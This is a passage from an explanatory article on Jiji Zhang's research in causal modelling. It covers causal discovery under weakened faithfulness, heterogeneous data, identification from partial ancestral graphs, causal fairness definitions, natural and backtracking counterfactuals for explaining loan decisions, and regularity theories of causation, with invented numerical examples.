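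Zhang later worked with Kun Zhang and others on a more practical method, described in *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022). The method first uses partial correlations to find which variables might be directly connected, then searches the remaining graphs. For linear systems with normal errors, the first step needs an assumption weaker than triangle-faithfulness (the version of the 2014 assumption that excludes only exact cancellation). The search also needs the true graph and its Markov equivalents to have fewer arrows than any other graph satisfying the Markov condition. The method was accurate in simulations with hundreds of variables. It would still get the cancelling exercise example wrong, because the rival graph has two arrows and the true graph has three.

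Work on the problem continued with *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026). Their method limits the expected share of false discoveries instead of trying to recover the whole graph. It requires an even weaker assumption than triangle-faithfulness, and its guarantee holds for finite samples. But they count a false discovery only when the output entails a dependence that the true graph does not. In the exercise example, the wrong arrow from weight to appetite would not count, because the true graph entails no independences.

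In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Jiaqi Zhang and Uhler (2026) argue that cancellation is common in biology because organisms have evolved ways to keep themselves stable. They use interventions to find effects that cancel. Changing exercise would alter appetite but not weight, while changing it and holding appetite fixed would alter weight and reveal the direct effect. This handles cancellation only where researchers can intervene, sometimes on several variables at once.

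### Data from different times and places

According to Lingnan University, Jiji Zhang led a project called "Philosophical Implications of Recent Advances in Causal Modeling" from August 2013 to January 2016, with Kun Zhang as co-investigator. Kun Zhang had earned a doctorate in computer science at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2005, then worked in Helsinki and at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. He joined Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department in August 2015, according to a biography on a UTAS symposium website (*kunzhang*).

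One of their joint projects developed a method for data from a process that changes over time or differs between places. Such changes can mislead ordinary algorithms. Suppose people in richer cities both use gyms more and eat out more, although neither habit affects the other. Data pooled from many cities will show a correlation between the two habits, but the correlation disappears within any one city, where the city's wealth is constant. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) set out the full method in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*.

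The method uses this fact by adding a variable C that records which city each case comes from, or when someone collected it. C stands in for everything that changes between cities, even if nobody has measured it. The first stage has three steps:

1. Draw an edge between every two variables, including C.
2. For each measured variable, look for a set of other measured variables that makes it independent of C, and delete its edge to C if there is one. A variable that keeps its edge has a mechanism that changes from city to city.
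3. For each pair of measured variables, look for a set, which may include C, that makes them independent. If there is one, delete their edge.

The tests must be able to detect relationships of any shape, since a variable may depend on C in complicated ways.

The second stage uses the changes to find causal directions. If appetite has the same distribution in every city but its effect on weight differs, then appetite is independent of C while weight is not, which shows that appetite causes weight. If appetite differs between cities but its effect on weight stays the same, then weight is independent of C given appetite, which again shows that appetite causes weight. With stable data, no pattern of independences could settle the direction between only two variables.

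The hardest case is when both the cause and its effect on the other variable change. Huang and colleagues assume that, without a hidden common cause, these changes are independent of each other. If one describes the same data in the wrong direction, the changes usually become dependent. In this invented example, weight equals appetite times its effect, plus an error with variance 1:

| City | Variance of appetite | Effect of appetite on weight | Variance of weight | Slope for predicting appetite from weight |
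|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |

We can't predict the size of appetite's effect in a city from the variance of appetite there, since every combination occurs. But in the other direction, a variance of 1.25 always goes with a slope of 0.4, and a variance of 5 with a slope of 0.8. The method measures the dependence in each direction and picks the direction with less.

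In one experiment, Huang and colleagues simulated systems of six variables, with changing mechanisms for four to six of them, and generated 100 data sets for each setting. With 600 cases from different sites, the method found 89% of the changing variables, and 98% of the variables it flagged were changing. With 1,500 cases, the figures were 93% and 99%. The reported F₁ score, which combines the two figures, rose from 0.93 to 0.96. Flagging every variable would have scored about 0.9, but about 17% of the flags would have been wrong, so the low rate of false alarms is better evidence for the method than the F₁ score.

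The method allows hidden common causes only if they are constant within each city or change smoothly over time. An inherited trait that varies among people in the same city and affects both appetite and weight would break this assumption, although the researchers discuss some extensions to such cases. The method also assumes faithfulness for a larger graph that includes the changing factors.

### Predicting interventions from a partial graph

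Zhang's third main project in these years was predicting the effects of interventions from a partial ancestral graph, a problem he had partly solved in 2008. His earlier rules missed some predictions that the graph supports. He developed a more powerful method with Amin Jaber and Elias Bareinboim, then computer scientists at Purdue University, in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018).

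An effect is identifiable from a partial ancestral graph if every causal structure compatible with the graph and the observed probabilities gives the same answer. Researchers cannot check these structures one by one, because they may contain any number of hidden variables. Jaber and colleagues first proved that certain properties of a partial ancestral graph also hold for parts of it. Their algorithm uses these properties to break up the problem and, where it can, calculate the effect of any set of variables on any other. In 2018 they had not shown that every effect the algorithm fails to find is unidentifiable.

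They closed this gap in "Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence: Completeness Results", which dblp lists under the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning. The new algorithm is complete for unconditional effects, written P(Y | do(X = x)). If the effect is identifiable, it returns a formula for calculating the effect from observed probabilities. If the algorithm fails, at least two compatible structures give different answers, so no other method could succeed without further information.

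In the earlier example with exercise, a gene variant, appetite and weight, the effect of appetite on weight is identifiable, but the effect of exercise on appetite is not, because a hidden variable may explain why the two are associated. If so, making people exercise more would not change their appetite.

Conditional effects, written P(Y | do(X = x), Z = z), need separate treatment. They describe what an intervention would do among people for whom Z then has a certain value. Suppose a programme makes everyone exercise for an hour a day, and we want to predict the weight of those who then have a large appetite. We cannot predict how many people that will be, since the effect of exercise on appetite is unidentifiable. But exercise can affect weight only through appetite, so

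P(weight | do(exercise), appetite) = P(weight | appetite).

The conditional effect is identifiable even though the effect of exercise on appetite is not. The complete algorithm of 2019 cannot handle all such cases. Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim published an algorithm for conditional effects later that year, and in 2022, with Adèle Ribeiro, they published a complete one. They also gave new rules, in the style of Pearl's do-calculus, and proved that these can derive every identifiable conditional effect. Zhang's 2008 calculus had been incomplete for such predictions.

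Completeness here assumes that the partial ancestral graph is correct and that researchers know nothing beyond it and the observed probabilities. Errors in the graph can lead to wrong predictions, and extra knowledge, such as the time order of the variables, may make more effects identifiable. The 2019 and 2022 results also assume no selection bias. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) addresses the case where selection bias is present.

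## Hong Kong Baptist University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong: fairness, explanation and counterfactuals, 2021 to 2026

By early 2022 Zhang had moved from Lingnan to the Department of Religion and Philosophy at Hong Kong Baptist University, where he also belonged to the Ethical and Theoretical AI Lab and the Centre for Applied Ethics. Zhang recalls becoming interested there in questions of AI ethics, especially about fairness and explanation, that causal models might help to answer. With Herman Cappelen and Rachel Sterken of the University of Hong Kong, he organised the Hong Kong Philosophy of AI Group. The group introduced itself in March 2022 with an online discussion of what "explainable" AI means and when it matters, according to the AI & Humanity Lab's *Zoom Roundtable* (2022).

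Zhang joined the Chinese University of Hong Kong as a professor in 2023. According to the speaker's biography for his 2024 online talk, *On the Core of Causal Reasoning Based on DAG Models*, he had advised the causality group at Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI laboratory. By then he was also Associate Dean (Research) of the Faculty of Arts, a post he still held in April 2025.

### Matching a definition of fairness to the problem

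Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness for machine learning. Some compare outcomes or error rates between groups, while others depend on whether a protected feature, such as race or sex, causes the outcome. In *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), Zeyu Tang, Jiji Zhang and Kun Zhang argued that one should first decide which kind of unfairness to address, because a definition that suits one kind can miss another. Tang worked with Kun Zhang at Carnegie Mellon.

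They use the example of a music school that selects violinists with the help of records from earlier years. One can ask at least three things about its fairness:

- Did earlier committees discriminate? This is a question about the process that produced the data. Causal definitions suit it, and the aim is to detect discrimination.
- If the earlier decisions were fair, does this year's method treat applicants fairly? Here definitions that compare outcomes or error rates are usually more suitable, and the aim is to regulate how the method uses information.
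- What happens later to the people the school rejects, and to their ethnic groups' presence among violinists? The school may be unable to fix this alone, and the remedy might be public investment in music lessons.

An invented example shows how a mismatch can hide discrimination. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply, and 40 in each group play well enough. Earlier committees admitted all 40 from A but only 20 from B. The school trains a model on these decisions and requires it to satisfy equalized odds, which means that the model must be equally likely to admit members of A and B among applicants the committees admitted, and also among those they rejected.

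A model that copies the committees exactly passes this test because it makes no errors for either group, but it still rejects the same 20 good violinists from group B. Equalized odds treats the committees' decisions as correct, although in this case the discrimination occurred in those decisions. The school should first have examined how group membership affected them.

Causal definitions can fail too, if an auditor applies them to the wrong causal graph. Tang and his colleagues imagine a program that predicts how many points basketball players will score. In their example, sex affects height, height affects a player's position, and position affects how many points the player actually scores. An auditor draws this graph but replaces "points" with "predicted points". The graph now implies that sex affects the prediction only through height and position.

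But the program may use sex directly. With unlimited data and a suitable formula, it would learn to ignore sex, because position already contains all the relevant information. An imperfect program might predict fewer points for a woman than for a man of the same height and position, and the auditor's graph has no arrow for that effect. Tang and colleagues found this substitution in several published papers. They recommend applying causal definitions to the real outcome, since the main reason to use them is to understand how that outcome came about.

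Even a correct causal graph does not show which influences are unfair. Most people would accept sex influencing a player's position through height, but a path of the same shape might be objectionable in another setting. A school or lender also cannot remove an influence from society by deleting an arrow from its model. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest studying how decisions change later data, then repeating the audit on the new data.

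Their framework helps people ask the right question, but they did not test whether auditors who use it make better decisions. It also leaves practitioners to choose a fairness standard, which is often what people disagree about.

### Counterfactuals that stay close to the data

To explain a decision, people often ask what would have happened had something been different. Such claims are called counterfactuals, and Judea Pearl's method for evaluating them is the standard one in causal modelling. Consider an invented loan applicant who earns $40,000 a year and has $15,000 in savings. In thousands of dollars, suppose that

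savings = 0.5 × income + error,

where the error has a standard deviation of 5. How much would the applicant have saved on an income of $50,000? Pearl's procedure has three steps, as von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) explain in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*:

1. Abduction: infer the unobserved influences from what actually happened. People who earn $40,000 save $20,000 on average, so this applicant's error is −5.
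2. Action: set income to 50 by an intervention and leave everything else in the model as it was.
3. Prediction: calculate the result. Savings would have been 0.5 × 50 − 5 = 20, or $20,000.

The intervention changes a variable and its effects but never its causes. So if we ask what would have happened if the applicant had saved more, their income stays at $40,000. This can produce very unusual cases. Savings of $35,000 would be three standard deviations above the average for that income, and if the errors are normally distributed, only about one person in 740 at that income has saved at least that much.

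The 2024 conference paper *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, by Hao, Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of a bus that brakes suddenly, causing a passenger, Tom, to fall and injure Jerry. On Pearl's reading, if Tom had stayed on his feet, the bus would still have braked just as hard. But there may be no records of anyone standing through such a stop, so a model trained on the records would have to extrapolate to predict what happens next. It is more realistic to suppose that the bus slowed down gradually.

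Letting earlier causes differ in this way is called backtracking. Von Kügelgen and colleagues had developed a full version that keeps every causal law intact and traces all changes back to background conditions. Savings of $35,000 might then result from an income of $80,000 with unchanged saving habits, from an unchanged income with very different habits, or from something in between. Choosing among these possibilities or weighing them requires a measure of closeness.

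Hao and his colleagues backtrack only as far as necessary. They call a counterfactual case natural if the variable in question and all its earlier causes have values not too extreme given their direct causes. A threshold, ε, sets how much of each tail of the distribution to exclude. Among the natural cases, they look for the one that changes these variables least, after putting them on a common scale. They then intervene on every variable that has to change and predict the effects as Pearl would.

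For the loan applicant, suppose we exclude savings more than two standard deviations from the average for a given income. Savings of $35,000 then require an income of at least $50,000, so the method raises income only to $50,000. If we had asked about savings of $25,000, the method would have left income unchanged and given the same result as Pearl's.

They proved that data and a known causal graph are enough to determine a natural counterfactual, where one exists, if each variable either always rises or always falls as its unobserved influence increases. The unobserved influences must also be independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes. The method therefore assumes much of what Zhang's earlier work tried to discover or avoid assuming.

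### How much the errors fell

The researchers first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true equations. In one system, n₁ caused n₂, and both caused n₃. They gave a machine learning model the causal graph and the data, then used it to answer counterfactual questions. In one case n₂ was 0.71, and they asked what n₃ would have been if n₂ had been 0.19. Pearl's procedure left n₁ unchanged, which produced a combination outside the data, and the model's prediction was wrong by 2.31. The new method changed n₁ as well, and the error was 0.03. Over the whole test set, the average error for questions of this kind fell by 62%, from 0.297 to 0.114.

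They also used computer-generated images of teapots. Six features of each image formed three pairs, with one feature in each pair causing the other. A separate program measured the features in the new images, and the researchers compared the results with the values they had asked for. The new method reduced the errors for these features by 23% to 59% when the causal links were strong, but it reduced four of the six errors by about 5% or less when the links were weak. This fits their explanation, since strong links mean that more combinations of features never occur in the data.

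These comparisons do not show that the new method answers Pearl's question better. When it changes n₁ along with n₂, it predicts n₃ for a different case that is more like the training data. It also skips questions for which it finds no natural case. In the simulation, n₁ had no causes to backtrack to, so any improvement on questions about changing n₁ came from leaving out unnatural cases. The average error for n₂ on those questions fell only from 0.477 to 0.434.

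Hao and colleagues accept that Pearl's counterfactuals, when correctly inferred, are better than natural counterfactuals at revealing causal relations and the effects of particular actions. But they are concerned that people may act on a model's answers when there is no good basis for them.

### Explaining a refused loan

A popular way to explain an AI model's output is to describe how the input would have to differ for the model to give another answer. Researchers usually want such an explanation to be plausible, meaning that it describes a case like those in the data. Many also want it to respect the causal relations among the features. In *On Plausible Counterfactual Explanations in XAI*, an April talk at Caltech, Zhang (2025) argued that these two requirements, "plausibility" and "causality", are in tension, and proposed to address this using recent work on generating counterfactuals.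 The programme in AI & Humanity Lab's *Philosophy of AI in Asia Workshop* (2024) lists a talk by him on the same subject for March 2025.

The loan applicant can illustrate one form the conflict might take, though the example is not Zhang's. Suppose the lender's model adds income to twice the savings, in thousands of dollars, and approves a loan if the total is at least 115. The applicant has an income of $40,000 and savings of $15,000, so the total is 40 + 2 × 15 = 70, and the lender refuses the loan. Would savings of $35,000 have been enough?

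| Counterfactual case | Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only savings change | $40,000 | $35,000 | 110 | refused |
| Income changes too, to keep the case plausible | $50,000 | $35,000 | 120 | approved |

The two ways of imagining larger savings give opposite answers. If the lender told the applicant that savings of $35,000 would have led to approval, and the applicant then inherited $20,000, the model would refuse again. The other answer, that larger savings would not have led to approval, is correct about the effect of savings alone, but it describes someone the lender almost never sees. The lender could avoid the false impression by mentioning both changes, but the applicant still would not learn how much each mattered.

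Baron (2023) argues in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* that an explanation should first give people true beliefs about what caused the model's output. An explanation can fail to do this and still feel satisfying because it is familiar or offers a clear plan. Baron argues that ordinary counterfactual explanations can supply some of the causal information needed, but not reliably all of it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) similarly argue for helping people understand a decision before advising them on how to change it.

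An unusual case may still be useful for understanding the model. The lender can run its model on any figures, so it can establish that larger savings alone would not have changed the decision, even if no applicant has ever had those figures. Plausibility matters more when the lender gives advice or predicts something outside the model, such as whether a person with those savings would repay.

There are other conflicts among the things people want from explanations. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that no method can meet all three of these conditions:

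- It always gives an explanation.
- It mentions only features that the actual case has.
- Changing exactly the features it mentions, in any way, is certain to change the decision.

The theorem shows that a designer may have to give up one reasonable requirement to meet others. It does not establish the tension Zhang describes, because its conditions do not cover plausibility or causal relations among features.

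### Regularities and interventions

In his more recent philosophical work, Zhang studies how interventions and counterfactuals relate to an older view of causation. The Chinese University of Hong Kong announced that he had won HK$935,000 for his project "Regularity-theoretic Interventionism and Counterfactual Reasoning". The money came from a 2024/25 Research Grants Council scheme that awards at most ten fellowships a year and gives researchers extended time away from other duties. Zhang said the project would bring together two approaches that appear to compete but are closely connected, and that it might have applications to generative AI.

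One approach is interventionism, the starting point of his 2011 paper with Spirtes. The other is the regularity theory, on which causation consists in non-redundant patterns of sufficient and necessary conditions. A short circuit does not start a fire by itself, but it may be enough together with flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler. The short circuit is a necessary part of that combination, although other combinations can also start fires. J. L. Mackie, who gave a well-known version of the theory, called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

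To rule out redundancy, later regularity theorists required that no part of a sufficient combination, and no whole combination in the list of alternatives, could be dropped. In 2023, Jiji Zhang and Kun Zhang argued for the further requirement that a factor be left out altogether if the remaining factors already determine whether the effect occurs.

An invented example shows the difference. A door opens exactly when someone has turned both of its keys. A lamp beside it is always off when only the first key has been turned, and always on when only the second has. Otherwise it may be on or off. The door is then open in exactly these situations:

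(first key turned and lamp on) or (second key turned and lamp off).

Every part of this pattern is needed. For instance, the first key alone does not open the door, and without the second alternative the pattern would miss cases where both keys are turned and the lamp is off. The earlier requirements therefore allow the lamp to count as a cause of the door's opening. The new requirement excludes the lamp because the positions of the two keys already determine whether the door is open.

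This is the counterpart of the minimality condition that Zhang and Spirtes defended in 2011. In a causal graph with arrows from both keys and the lamp to the door, one could delete the lamp's arrow without violating the causal Markov condition. The new requirement also brings the regularity theory closer to interventionism, because for each factor there must be two possible situations that differ in that factor and in the effect but not in the other factors in the pattern, much as in a controlled experiment.

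A strict requirement may exclude real causes, such as the switch in the earlier fan and heater example. Zhang had discussed apparent counterexamples to non-redundancy in *N in INUS*, a talk he gave while at Lingnan. In the 2023 work, he and Kun Zhang replied that regularity theorists already have to explain away similar cases for their weaker requirements, and can do the same here. They also allowed that a researcher may exclude a factor only for now, since new observations could show that it makes a difference.

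The project also concerns the logic of counterfactuals. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis both evaluated a counterfactual by looking at the possible situations where its "if" clause is true and picking out those most like the actual situation. Stalnaker assumed a single most similar situation, while Lewis allowed ties. Suppose a fair coin was not tossed. On Lewis's view, "if tossed, it would have landed heads" and "if tossed, it would have landed tails" can both be false, which Stalnaker's logic does not allow.

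Standard causal models, whose graphs contain no loops and whose equations fix the value of every variable, fit Stalnaker's assumption because each intervention has exactly one outcome once the background conditions are given. With loops, the equations may have several solutions or none, so it is less clear which logic applies. "On Stalnakerian and Lewisian Causal Models", which Zhang published with J. Fang in 2025, is about how causal models relate to the two logics. In his 2024 talk on causal graphs, Zhang took a more abstract approach and showed that the causal part of Pearl's do-calculus can be reduced to a single principle of modularity, roughly that an intervention on one variable leaves the mechanisms behind the others unchanged.

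Another 2025 paper, "Actual Causation and Minimality", with R. De Clercq and Fang, is about the causes of particular events. Suppose Ann unlocks a door just before Ben would have. The door would have ended up unlocked without her, so a simple counterfactual test wrongly implies that she did not cause it to be unlocked. Regularity theorists have a related problem, because they must explain why only Ann's action counts as the cause when either person's action would have been enough.
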